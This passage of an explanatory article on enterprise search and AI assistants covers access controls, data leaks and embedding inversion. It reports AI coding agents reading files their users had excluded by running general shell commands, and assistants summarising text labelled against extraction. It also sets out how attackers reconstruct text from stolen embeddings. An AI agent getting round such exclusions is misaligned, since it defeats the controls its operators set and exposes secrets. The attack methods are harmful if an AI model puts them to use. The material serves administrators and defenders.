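In the original version of Restricted Content Discovery, a file could still appear in search and Copilot if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this gap and remove the Copilot buttons from the affected sites, and it later said the change would reach all customers by late September. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), an article for administrators, called the gap a corner case and predicted that closing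 it would have no dramatic effect. The change does matter in one situation. If Sam once opened Pay 2026 out of curiosity, Copilot could previously have kept using it in answers to Sam.

### Do other AI tools respect these rules?

Many companies connect AI assistants from firms other than Microsoft to their SharePoint files. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports the company's tests on 18 May 2026 of how Copilot and three competitors treated files under different conditions. It recommends Copilot, which Microsoft sells. The testers gave each tool the same instruction to summarise a named file, along with a link to it. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude on Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

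Several of the conditions involve a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that someone attaches to a document. A label can just mark the file, or it can also encrypt it and limit what readers may do with the text, for example by forbidding them to extract it. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a rule that acts on such labels, and the one in this test was set to stop Copilot from processing the file. "Sensitive data" here means recognisable patterns such as card numbers. Unlike the similarly named Restricted Content Discovery, Restricted Access Control lets only members of chosen groups open a site.

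| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no permission | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| User has permission; no label or sensitive data | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Sensitive data, no label | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Sensitive data, label, DLP policy against Copilot | Blocked | Access | Access | Access |
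| Encrypting label; user has permission | Access | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt |
| Encrypting label, DLP policy against Copilot | Blocked | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt | Decrypts a "content preview" |
| Encrypting label that forbids extraction; file open in Excel | Blocked | Extracts and summarises | Not applicable | Extracts and summarises |
| Restricted Content Discovery; user recently used the file | Finds it | Finds it after several explicit prompts | Finds it | Finds it |
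| Restricted Content Discovery; no recent use | Does not find it, but works if the file is open | Does not find it | Does not find it | Does not find it |
| Restricted Access Control; user in an allowed group | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Restricted Access Control; user not in an allowed group | Reports that the file is not accessible | No access | No access | Reports finding the file and summarises it from search metadata |

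For ChatGPT and Gemini, connectors that copy files in advance apply the permissions as they stood at the last copy.

The four tools mostly agree on permissions. No tool opened a file the user had no right to open, because the competitors also request files from Microsoft's servers on the user's behalf, and the servers check the user's permissions. The tools also agree on Restricted Content Discovery, probably because they rely on Microsoft's search to find the files. Microsoft applied both kinds of rule before the tool received anything.

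The tools differ on labels and DLP policies, which depend on the tool's cooperation. The policy in the test blocked processing by Copilot, so it resembles a robots.txt file addressed to a single crawler. It is hardly surprising that the other tools did not apply it, though Microsoft presents this as a security gap in its competitors' products. The finding is still useful to customers who assumed that the policy covered every AI tool, because their labelled files are open to the other three. The extraction result is more worrying, because ChatGPT and Claude summarised text labelled as not to be extracted, a restriction that did not apply only to Copilot.

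The last condition may not be as bad for Claude as it looks. Claude summarised a file that the user could not open, using metadata, the descriptive details that come with a search result. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would extend Restricted Access Control to Microsoft 365 search, so that users would see only results they had permission to access. This suggests that Microsoft's own search had been supplying the metadata.

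Individual results deserve some caution. Claude did not decrypt a labelled file in one condition but showed a preview of its contents in the next, although the only stated difference was a Copilot policy that should not have affected Claude. Something else must have varied, perhaps the file or the attempt, and Microsoft doesn't report how many files or attempts it used. The test also started from a link to a known file, so it is weaker evidence about accidental discovery, in which the user asks a general question and the assistant picks the file. The summer changes to Restricted Content Discovery have also made the result for recently used files out of date, at least in Copilot.

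### Can a rule fail inside the product it was written for?

Copilot broke one of these rules in early 2026. Microsoft had extended its DLP policies from files to emails so that companies could stop Copilot from processing messages with certain labels. Microsoft (2025) had announced the change the previous June. On 21 January customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using such messages anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation, a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not seem to be affected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

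A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is a fair point, because the users had written the emails themselves. But the policy had little to do with permission, since the customers already trusted these employees with the emails. They had set it to keep the text away from Copilot, and for some weeks it did not do so for one of the most obvious folders in a mailbox.

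The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired policy on a labelled email about a fictional Project Bunny. Copilot withheld the email's contents but confirmed that an internal reference to the project existed and was marked as sensitive. A line in robots.txt can similarly reveal that a path exists and that the site owner wants crawlers to avoid it. The only reader in this test was the person who wrote the email.

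Programmers have met similar failures in coding assistants, which read a project's files to suggest changes. Many projects contain a file with passwords or access keys, and programmers can tell the assistant to skip it by listing it in an ignore file or in the assistant's settings. In GitHub Copilot, an administrator can exclude files. For a long time these exclusions applied to suggestions and chat but not to some newer features. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that the command-line version and the agent mode in code editors, in which the assistant works through a task by itself, did not support them. On 2 September 2026, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* announced that the command-line version and the Copilot app now did. The announcement did not mention agent mode in editors.

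GitHub cautions that even when a file is excluded, the code editor may pass on information drawn from it, such as the types of data it defines.

Cursor, a competing code editor with its own ignore file, has had similar trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 catalogue of problems with AI agents and files, traces several user reports to agents reading ignored files through general system commands. These are forum complaints, so they do not show how often it happens. As in Klein's paper, the rule covered the usual way of reading a file, but the program had another way that bypassed the rule. An agent that can run any command its user can run has many such ways, so it is safer to keep keys where the agent's account cannot read them than to rely on an ignore file.

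### What are exclusion rules good for?

Telling search tools to skip certain files is useful because it reduces accidental discovery. Most people who found strangers' files through AltaVista or Google were not determined intruders, and an employee who asks Copilot a casual question about pay usually isn't one either. If the pay folder is on a site under Restricted Content Discovery, Copilot will not include it in the answer.

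But Copilot will not find the file for Priya in HR either, and she needs it for her work. Microsoft cautions that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leaves Copilot with less to draw on and makes its answers less accurate. An exclusion rule like this treats everyone alike. Robots.txt does distinguish between visitors, but only by the names that crawlers give themselves. A company that wants Priya but not Sam to find the file has to use permissions, which also stop Sam from opening it if a colleague forwards the link.

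Exclusion is therefore most useful as a stopgap while somebody corrects the permissions. Microsoft describes both of its tools this way, and calls Restricted SharePoint Search a short-term solution. Berry (2026) notes in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the tool's 100-site limit and its effect on ordinary search kept it from working at scale, and that its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, may require customers to buy additional licences.

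The stopgap will stop working on 31 January 2027, without extensions, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Microsoft will not move customers' settings to the replacement automatically. If an administrator does nothing, content the tool was hiding may become discoverable. In Microsoft's example, Alex could again get answers from the budgeting site unless somebody has corrected its permissions by then.

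## Does removing a file remove what the index learned from it?

A company that finds Pay 2026 on its public web server will usually take the file down, but people may still be able to read the salaries in a search engine's index.

### The cached copy

Google used to store a copy of each page from its crawler's last visit and offer it next to the search result. *When machine metadata fails, address humans* (Spinellis, 2002), published in the RISKS Digest, describes a small software company whose page for an unreleased program was already in Google. The company, which sold a program for managing robots.txt files, added a note telling visitors that Google had picked up the page "before we intended". Spinellis thought such notes could only partially contain leaks, because old content persists on the web.

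If HR deleted Pay 2026 on Monday and Google had last crawled it on Sunday, a stranger could still open Google's cached copy on Tuesday. The company's server would have no record of that view, just as it has no record of a Google search.

Owners could add a noarchive tag to a page to tell search engines not to offer a cached copy. As with noindex, the engine had to fetch the page to read the tag, so the tag did not help once the owner had taken the page down. Google also removed pages on request, but the owner had to notice the leak first. *Dont Expect Privacy on the Web* (Seltzer, 2004) advised owners to search their own sites and follow Google's instructions for removing whatever should not be there. Removing a page from Google did not remove it from other engines or delete copies that people had saved. Seltzer also advised keeping sensitive data off the web "even for brief periods of time".

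### Private code in Copilot

GitHub hosts code in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, which sells AI security products, looked into a claim that OpenAI was exposing private repositories. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the repository in question had once been public. By then GitHub returned a "not found" error for it, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had the pages in its index.

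Lasso then found its own code in Microsoft's public Copilot chatbot, not the version that searches a company's files. *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* (2025) quotes Lasso co-founder Ophir Dror, who told TechCrunch that someone had briefly made the repository public by mistake and Bing had indexed and cached it. Copilot could get the code from Bing's cache, so the leak did not depend on the language model having learned it, despite the word "training" in the title.

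To measure the problem, the researchers listed repositories that had been public at any point in 2024 and picked out those since deleted or made private. Lasso (2025) reported on 26 February that it had extracted more than 20,000 of them, affecting over 16,000 organisations, including IBM, Google, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The repositories contained over 300 access keys and other secrets, and revealed more than 100 internal software packages open to "dependency confusion", in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name and the company's tools fetch that one by mistake.

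Lasso had told Microsoft about the exposure in November 2024, and in January 2025 Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache. According to a press report reposted in Kowatek's *Copilot exposes private GitHub pages, some removed by Microsoft*, Lasso found in January that Copilot was still making the repositories available. If so, the restriction had not stopped Copilot from using the cache.

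Lasso has products to sell, and its headline calls the repositories private although each had once been public. Its figures show how much the cache held, not how many strangers read it. Still, the mechanism is the one Spinellis described, except that a chatbot replaces the link to the cached page. The owner of a leaked access key can cancel it and make every copy useless, but a company has no such remedy for leaked salaries.

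### Shared ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that let search engines list it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google. They included mental health disclosures, internal job evaluations and proprietary code, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT Search-Index Option After Sensitive Chats Surface Online*, a summary of press coverage.

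OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and said users had to opt in, first by choosing a chat and then by ticking the box. But he conceded, in a statement printed by Search Engine Land, that it gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. The feature met the rule Steven Bellovin proposed in 1996, that files should become available only after someone takes positive action, but people still exposed things they had not meant to.

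MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search* reported that OpenAI also worked with the search companies to remove what they had indexed. OpenAI could not remove every copy. Particle.news noted that some conversations remained in search caches and in the Internet Archive.

### What does a RAG system keep?

A company that runs its own RAG system controls the index, which should make deletion easier, but the system creates many pieces of data from one document. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. They found that private data can leak at several points between the original document and the model's answer, and that few of the papers specify which leak they address.

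The system would hold about thirty chunks of text and thirty embeddings for the PDF of Pay 2026. Depending on the design, it might also hold keyword index entries, summaries of the PDF and the whole folder, and logs of questions, retrieved chunks and answers. If the company has trained a model on its documents, some of the content may be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

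Most of these items are readable text, so they obviously have to be deleted. Embeddings look harmless. Some companies send only the embeddings to a database provider and keep the text themselves, because they assume nobody can read a list of numbers.

### How does someone turn an embedding back into text?

Reconstructing a text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. In the two-number example from the first section, "Annual base pay by employee" had the position (4, 2). Suppose a thief has those two numbers but not the text, and can run the embedding model on any text. The thief guesses "Earning an extra day of leave", which the model places at (1, 3), a similarity of 0.71 to the target. The target is 3 higher for money and 1 lower for time off, so the next guess should be more about money. "What are people earning?" is at (3, 1), and its similarity is 0.99. The thief keeps guessing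 until the similarity reaches 1.

If two numbers represented each text, many texts would share a position, but real models often use 768 or more, so a perfect match almost certainly means the right text.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues automated this with a method called Vec2Text, described in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They embedded five million Wikipedia passages and trained a language model to produce each passage from its embedding. The first guesses shared many words with the original but were never exactly right. So they trained a second model to correct a guess, given the target embedding, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two. The method recovered 40% of the texts exactly after 20 rounds of correction, and 92% after 50 rounds with several candidates kept at each round.

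Those texts were 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words, since a token is a word or part of one. For passages of about 81 tokens, embedded with an OpenAI model, exact recovery fell to 8%. But a partly wrong reconstruction can still reveal private details. On 32-token extracts from hospital notes containing invented patient names, the method recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names.

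The result holds up when the conditions stay the same. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, recovered 94%, compared with 92% in the original. When applied to 32-token texts, a model trained on longer passages recovered only about 5%, compared with 61% for the original model trained on that length. Without training on passwords, it still recovered 36% of a sample of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones.

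The newest measurements cover embedding models that companies use now. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on 8.8 million web passages for each of three models. Training it for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

| Test | Embedding model | Length of text | Exactly recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
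| Morris and colleagues, Wikipedia | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues, web passages | OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues, web passages | OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, health-related prompts | OpenAI 3-small | 60–80 characters | 47% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, general prompts | OpenAI 3-small | 60–80 characters | 25% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, Wikipedia | OpenAI 3-small | 60–80 characters | 14% |
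| Elaasar and Lopes, program code | OpenAI 3-small | 60–80 characters | 10% |

The lower figures in 2026 don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time. The high figure for health prompts may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess easily. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well their model would do without the embedding.

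### What does an attacker need?

An attacker needs the embeddings themselves, which ordinary users of a RAG system never see, and usually some access to the model that made them. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that older methods also require millions of leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This is an obstacle if the embedding model is private, but anyone can make the pairs with a commercial model. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million documents at $35.

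Zero2Text needs no such pairs. A language model proposes possible next words, and the attacker embeds some of the resulting texts and keeps those closest to the target. The researchers gave the older methods only 1,000 pairs, made from a different kind of text. They measured success by ROUGE-L, which scores the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. Against OpenAI's models, Zero2Text scored about 0.26 and Vec2Text under 0.1. A score of 0.26 is enough to reveal the subject and some of the wording, but not a whole sentence.

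The attacker may not need to know which embedding model the company uses. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified the model behind a search system by sending it questions and comparing the documents it returned with those each candidate model would retrieve. The attacker needs a copy of the document collection, so this works on public collections but not on a private folder. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that an attacker with only a stolen set of embeddings could translate them into another model's embeddings, accurately enough to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes.

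Each chunk of Pay 2026 has 1,400 characters, about twenty times the length of Elaasar and Lopes's texts, so these methods are unlikely to recover one exactly. A thief might still learn that the file is a pay list and get some of the names. A short chat message giving one person's new salary is more exposed.

Quantization, which stores each number in the embedding less precisely, helps in some cases. Seputis and Langerak found that it cut the reconstruction score on one dataset from 59 to 19 out of 100 without making search worse. In another test, described below, the score after 8-bit quantization was still 93% of the original. The original score was already low, and a rough reconstruction probably depends less on the fine detail that quantization removes.

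Hidden activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs lead to different activations and gave a method for recovering the exact text from them. A company that stores these activations should treat them as the document itself.

### Do vector databases delete what they are told to delete?

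Databases of embeddings often use a structure called HNSW, which links each embedding to its near neighbours so a search can move from one to the next. Removing an embedding could break the paths that run through it, so many databases only mark it as deleted and omit it from search results.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in one such database, ChromaDB, and deleted 500 with the normal command. ChromaDB stopped returning the deleted extracts, but its files did not shrink, and the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from them practically unchanged. In FAISS, a search library, the index type they tested had no working delete function. A third product, Weaviate, used more disk space after the deletion, which is consistent with it keeping the deleted embeddings, though the researchers could not extract them from its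 files.

Inverting the deleted embeddings with Vec2Text recovered about a quarter of the personal names and nearly half of the places in 98 biographies of living people. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. It also recovered the patient's gender in 73% of cases, though guessing would probably be right in about half.

The paper concludes that an attacker need not know the embedding model, but its results suggest otherwise. The ROUGE-L score was 0.207 when the inversion model matched the embeddings and 0.020 on embeddings from OpenAI. The attack also requires the database's files, so the attacker is probably an insider or someone who has stolen a backup.

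An operator can remove deleted embeddings by rebuilding the index from the remaining documents. Chakraborttii and colleagues object that this does nothing about copies made earlier. They propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records, compared with over two seconds for a rebuild. But their objection seems to apply to their own remedy too. Embeddings have to be readable during searches, so an ordinary backup from that time would contain them unencrypted. Destroying the key protects an old backup only if the operator encrypted the backup with that key.

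### Withdrawing one document

Suppose the company's AI assistant has indexed the PDF of Pay 2026, and HR wants the file removed. Before deleting anything, the operator should list everything the system made from the PDF. This is easy if the system tagged each item with the PDF's identifier when creating it, and very hard otherwise.

| What exists | How to remove it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF, old versions, the copy in the recycle bin | Delete these first, or the next sync may index them again | Look for them with an administrator's account |
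| About 30 chunks and their keyword entries | Delete by the PDF's identifier | Count the entries: 30 before, none after |
| About 30 embeddings | Delete by identifier, then rebuild the index | Repeat a search that used to find them |
| Summaries of the PDF and of its folder | Delete the first and write the second again | Search them for names from the PDF |
| Saved answers, chat histories, logs | Delete entries that used the PDF | Search them for a salary from the PDF |
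| Model weights, if the company trained on the PDF | Go back to an earlier version, or retrain without it | Check the list of training documents |
| Backups | Let them expire, and note the date | After any restore, delete everything again |

The folder summary is easy to miss because it doesn't belong to any single document. If it mentions the salary range, the assistant can still answer a question about pay after every chunk of the PDF is deleted.

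In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether searches still returned deleted records, using a check that an operator can copy. They found a query that returned a record in first place, deleted the record by its identifier, and ran the query again. Because some databases apply deletions with a delay, they waited two to five seconds for the hosted ones. In 270 trials across five databases, no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results.

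They also argue that a deleted record leaves a trace in later results. In 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting the first result shifted the average position of the top five results more than deleting a similar record from outside the top five. But this would happen even if deletion were perfect, because deleting one of the top five lets another record in, while deleting one from further down changes little. Rebuilding the index did not remove the shift, as one would expect if there was no trace to remove. A better test would compare the results with those from an index that had never contained the record.

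For Pay 2026, the operator might ask "What does Reyes earn?" before and after the deletion. An administrator's account is best for this, because a permission filter that hides a chunk looks the same as a deletion. The operator should also read the retrieved passages, since the model may decline to answer even when they include the salary.

The logs should be deleted last, because the test questions add new entries with Reyes's name, and the old entries may be the only record of which employees asked about pay and what the assistant told them. HR will want to read the old entries first.

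## How did company search engines learn to respect permissions?

Priya needs Pay 2026, so deleting it or excluding it from search won't work, and the search engine has to apply permissions. In 2006, makers of company search engines disagreed publicly about how to do that. Companies that connect AI assistants to private files now face the same choice.

### The crawler that reads everything

In the textbook chapter *Enterprise Search*, Hawking calls the crawler's ability to read every restricted file "omniscient access" and notes that the engine must then enforce everyone's restrictions without a mistake.

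A crawler with so much access can do damage even when nobody is searching. Administrators at a university Hawking knew had set up a web address that deleted a page whenever someone requested that address. They used it to delete a page, then edited the page and put it back. The server's log was online and listed their request as a link. When the crawler read the log, it followed the link and deleted the page again.

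The simplest way to separate users is to divide the documents into collections, such as one for everybody, one for finance and one for HR. The engine searches only the collections open to an employee's role, so it doesn't have to check permissions on individual files. But this works only if everyone who may read one file in a collection may read them all. The finance director may open Pay 2026 but does not belong to HR, so the file fits neither the HR collection nor the finance one. Hawking says most organisations have permissions too complex for this method.

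Another option is to let the search administrator decide who may find each document. In *How Secure Is Your Search?*, Leyba (2006), who worked on search at IBM, objected that this would repeat work the owners had already done in their own systems and would require the administrator to know the whole company's access rules. Leyba wanted the engine to use the existing permissions, either by copying them in advance or by checking them in the source system during each search.

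### Early binding

Early binding means copying the ACLs into the index along with the text. KMWorld's *Restricted Access*, a white paper by the search company Vivísimo, starts with the crudest version. The engine attaches to each document the names of all the people who may read it, and adds the searcher's name to every query:

```
salary AND users:"Sam"
```

In Vivísimo's engine, each name added about as much to the index as one more word in the document. A canteen menu open to all 900 employees would carry the equivalent of 900 extra words, as would every other file open to everyone. Listing groups instead of individuals removes most of this overhead. The menu needs only the name of the all-staff group, and Pay 2026 needs the HR group and the finance director.

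Suppose Priya searches for "salary". The engine first looks up which groups she belongs to in the company's staff directory. Hyland's *Document Level Security*, the manual for a product called Perceptive Search, explains that this lookup has to include groups inside other groups, and built-in ones such as Everyone. The engine then rewrites the query:

```
salary AND groups:(priya OR hr OR all-staff)
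```

The search engine handles the group names like any other search terms. Pay 2026 is listed under both "salary" and "hr", so Priya gets it. Sam's query includes "sam", "facilities" and "all-staff", but Pay 2026 isn't listed under any of them, so it never enters Sam's results.

Funnelback's *Document level security*, the manual for another search product, compares the stored entries to locks and the user's groups to keys. By default, one matching key is enough. That rule is too simple for ACLs that also deny access. If a file's ACL allows HR but denies temporary staff, a temp working in HR should be refused despite having a matching key. Perceptive Search therefore stores whether each entry allows or denies access, and Funnelback lets administrators install a different matching rule.

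### What does late binding cost?

Late binding leaves the permissions in the source system. The engine ranks all the matches regardless of who is searching. It then goes down the list, checking with the source whether the user may read each file, until it has enough results to show. Leyba called this impersonation, because the engine contacts the source as if it were the user.

The source applies its own current rules, however complicated. Hawking gives the strictest requirement that late binding can meet. If an employee's role changes at 5.00 pm, at 5.01 pm they should find all the documents for the new role and no others. If the source is offline, the engine drops its files from the results. Leyba thought this did little harm, since the user probably could not have opened them anyway.

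The drawback is the number of checks. If the user is allowed to read only 2% of the matching files, the engine checks about fifty files for each one it can show, so it needs about 500 checks to fill a page of ten results. In general, filling a page of k results takes about k/p checks, where p is the fraction of matching files the user is allowed to read. The table shows how long these checks would take one after another, assuming 5 milliseconds each for a nearby server and 50 for a distant one.

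| Share of matches the user may read | Checks for 10 results | Nearby server | Distant server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 50% | 20 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 10% | 100 | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2% | 500 | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 seconds | over 8 minutes |

These averages assume that the readable files are scattered evenly through the ranking. Even then, the number of checks would vary by chance. At 2%, about a third of searches would need fewer than 340 checks or more than 660.

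The fraction p depends on the query as well as the person. Sam can probably read nearly every file that mentions the canteen and almost none that mention salaries, so the engine is slowest when people with few rights search for restricted subjects. If 3,000 files match and Sam may read six, the engine checks all 3,000 to find them. It also has to check every match to display a correct total, even for Priya.

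Engines can run permission checks in parallel, which shortens the wait but puts the same load on the source. They can also reduce the number of checks. According to Hyland, older versions of Perceptive Search checked only enough files to fill the first page of results and looked for repeated patterns in the permissions. If 300 files in a folder have identical ACLs, one check could cover all of them.

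In 2006 Peter Bailey of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, studied with Hawking and Matson how much permission checks slow searches. According to Hawking's summary in the textbook, checking every document in a large set of results slowed searches considerably, especially when the documents were outside the local network. Storing the permissions in the search engine reduced the delay. In *Secure Search inside the Enterprise*, the abstract of a talk about the work, Bailey (2007) joked that the problem was "so easy in theory that no one has written papers about it". The check had proved mostly easy to build in practice too, but users' expectations of search made it hard to do properly. The measurements came from an experimental setup, so they are better evidence of what causes the delay than of how long a particular company's staff would wait.

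### The argument of 2006

Oracle, the database company, released a search engine for companies in March 2006. Its crawler worked out in advance which files a user could open. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, said that Google had never been good at security and claimed, "We have the security problem solved," according to a report carried by the mailing list Information Security News (2006).

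Google sold a competing product, the Google Search Appliance. In August, Google's *Secure Search in the Enterprise* (2006) attributed some of the difficulty to the systems that held the documents, most of which "weren't designed with high powered, sub-second, secure search in mind". In December, Mangtani (2006), the appliance's product manager, called early binding "impractical (if not impossible)" for most companies in *Document-level security with Enterprise Search*. ACLs change often, so a copy soon becomes outdated and confidential material can leak. There was also no standard way to read ACLs from different systems. Mangtani wrote that Microsoft's new SharePoint search enforced permissions only on files stored in SharePoint.

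Google therefore stayed with late binding. Mangtani said Google would support early binding once document systems had a standard way to report their ACLs and announce changes to them. The post did not mention how long late binding takes, which was the weakness of Google's product.

Many search companies accepted the risk that Mangtani had correctly described. Funnelback, which grew out of CSIRO's search work, stopped supporting late binding by default because of its "large performance cost". Perceptive Search moved to early binding in 2010. Coveo's *Management of security identities and item permissions* describes early binding as the method Coveo's crawlers use today, and ServiceNow's *Content security in AI Search* describes it as the default, with late binding as a slower fallback. Companies may have preferred early binding because users notice slow searches, but hardly anyone notices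 an outdated permission until it gives the wrong person access.

### How long does a copied permission stay wrong?

If an index copies permissions once a day, a change made at a random moment takes effect in search after 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most, plus the time the copying takes. Until then, someone who has lost access to a file can still find it through search, and someone who has just gained access cannot.

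The delay usually matters most when people leave the company or move to another department. The KMWorld paper therefore recommends storing only the ACLs and looking up group membership at search time. Even with early binding, an employee who moves from HR to sales at 5.00 pm then stops finding HR's files by 5.01 pm, as long as somebody has updated the HR group.

The ACLs of individual files change less often. Perceptive Search can refresh the stored ACLs on a schedule without rebuilding the rest of the index. The paper's worst case is discovering that the wrong people can open a confidential file, or that the file was indexed by mistake. For that case, it suggests a block list that immediately removes the file from everyone's results, but describes this as a crude measure. Pay 2026 would disappear from Priya's results too until the next update.

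### Translating other systems' rules

Early binding has another drawback, which more frequent copying does not reduce. The search engine must reproduce the access decisions of each source system. Leyba gave examples of how much the rules differ. A file system controls who may read, write or run a file, a database can restrict single columns, and a document management system can make a document available only for a certain period. An engine that converts all these rules into one common format keeps only the features they share.

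Mistakes in translating permissions can expose files. On Windows, a person may have the right to read a file but not to open the folder that contains it, so in practice they cannot reach the file. Perceptive Search copied the file's ACL but not the folder's restriction, so it showed the file in search results. The owners had relied on people being unable to find the file, like the Unix users who hide files in directories that others cannot list.

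Mistakes can also hide files from people who are entitled to them. The first version of early binding in Perceptive Search did not recognise groups defined on a single server, so it left out files that users could read only through such a group. Staff are likely to report a missing file, but unlikely to report finding files they shouldn't see.

### Filtering first and checking afterwards

Leyba's answer was to combine the two methods. The engine stores broad permissions, such as who may open each site or database, and uses them to filter out most of the files the user may not open. It then checks the remaining results with the source system, which makes the final decision.

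Suppose 5,000 files match a search and Sam may read 100 of them. With late binding alone, filling a page of ten results takes about 500 checks. If the stored permissions first remove every file on sites that Sam cannot open, perhaps 125 files remain, including the 100 that Sam may read. Four out of five checks then succeed, so the engine needs about 13 to fill the page.

IBM built its company search product this way. For documents in Lotus Notes, a system for e-mail and shared databases, the index can store who may use each server and each database. The method assumes that a person who can open a database can probably open most of the documents in it. But if all staff can open a site with 400 HR-only files, the first filter leaves those files in Sam's results, and the engine has to reject them one by one.

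| Situation | Early binding | Late binding | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User loses access to a file | File stays in results until the next update | File disappears at once | File disappears at once |
| User gains access to a file | File stays hidden until the next update | File appears at once | File may stay hidden until the next update |
| Source system is offline | Results still appear | Engine drops its files | Engine drops its files |
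| User may read few of the matches | No extra checks | Many checks | Few checks, if the broad permissions are a good guide |

The combined method still wrongly hides some files, because the second check cannot restore a file that the first filter removed. For secrecy, this is better than showing a file to someone who should not see it.

The second check protects only the features that use it. In IBM's product, it did not apply when a user exported search results, so the user could download documents that the check had correctly hidden on the results page.

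### Synced and federated connectors

An AI assistant usually reads a company's files through a connector to the system that stores them. A synced connector uses early binding. It copies the files in advance, typically with their permissions, and the assistant searches the copy. A federated connector leaves the files in the source system and sends a search there when the user asks a question. The search runs in the user's name, so the source returns only what that user may see.

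Federated search is older than AI assistants. Hawking describes an Australian government agency with offices in nine cities, connected by lines about as fast as a dial-up modem. People made so few searches that copying every office's files to a central index was not worthwhile, and it made more sense to send each search to the offices. KMWorld's *Access With Security*, a vendor's paper from 2008, promoted federated search as a cure for out-of-date central indexes.

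Microsoft warned in its May 2026 paper comparing Copilot with competitors that synced connectors create a "stale permissions window", because a permission change in SharePoint doesn't affect the connector's copy until the next sync. Microsoft recommended federated connectors and, for any copies vendors do keep, a fresh permission check whenever someone asks a question.

Microsoft was arguing for its own product, but the warning also applies to Azure AI Search, another Microsoft service, which programmers use to build RAG systems. According to its documentation, a changed permission takes effect in search only after the next successful sync. The feature for copying SharePoint permissions is still in preview. If a file has its own ACL, the next scheduled sync picks up any change to it. If the file takes its permissions from a folder, an administrator has to request a refresh after changing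 the folder's permissions, although another part of the documentation lists such files among those that update automatically.

Pay 2026 is such a file. If HR finds that all staff can open the shared folder and corrects its permissions, the next sync may or may not stop an assistant built on this service from answering Sam's questions about pay. Until Microsoft resolves the contradiction, an administrator should request the refresh anyway.

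The service also has the translation problem. It doesn't apply SharePoint's information management policies, some of which restrict who can open a document. The programmer also has to set it up to attach a document's permissions to every chunk, because a search returns chunks. The thirty chunks made from the PDF of Pay 2026, for example, need thirty copies of the ACL.

Copying permissions also requires an account with broad access. To read SharePoint's ACLs, the indexing program needs the Sites.FullControl.All permission, which gives it much more access than the read-only account Microsoft used to recommend for SharePoint's own crawler. *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), a post by Microsoft engineers, describes a narrower arrangement that uses Sites.Selected, a permission meant for access to chosen sites only.

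### Why did ChatGPT stop copying files?

In June 2026 OpenAI still offered companies both kinds of connector. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*, an administrator could let ChatGPT copy the company's Google Drive files and their permissions through a central account. The first copy took between a few hours and a few days, and after that ChatGPT synced changes continuously. OpenAI did not say how long a withdrawn permission took to sync.

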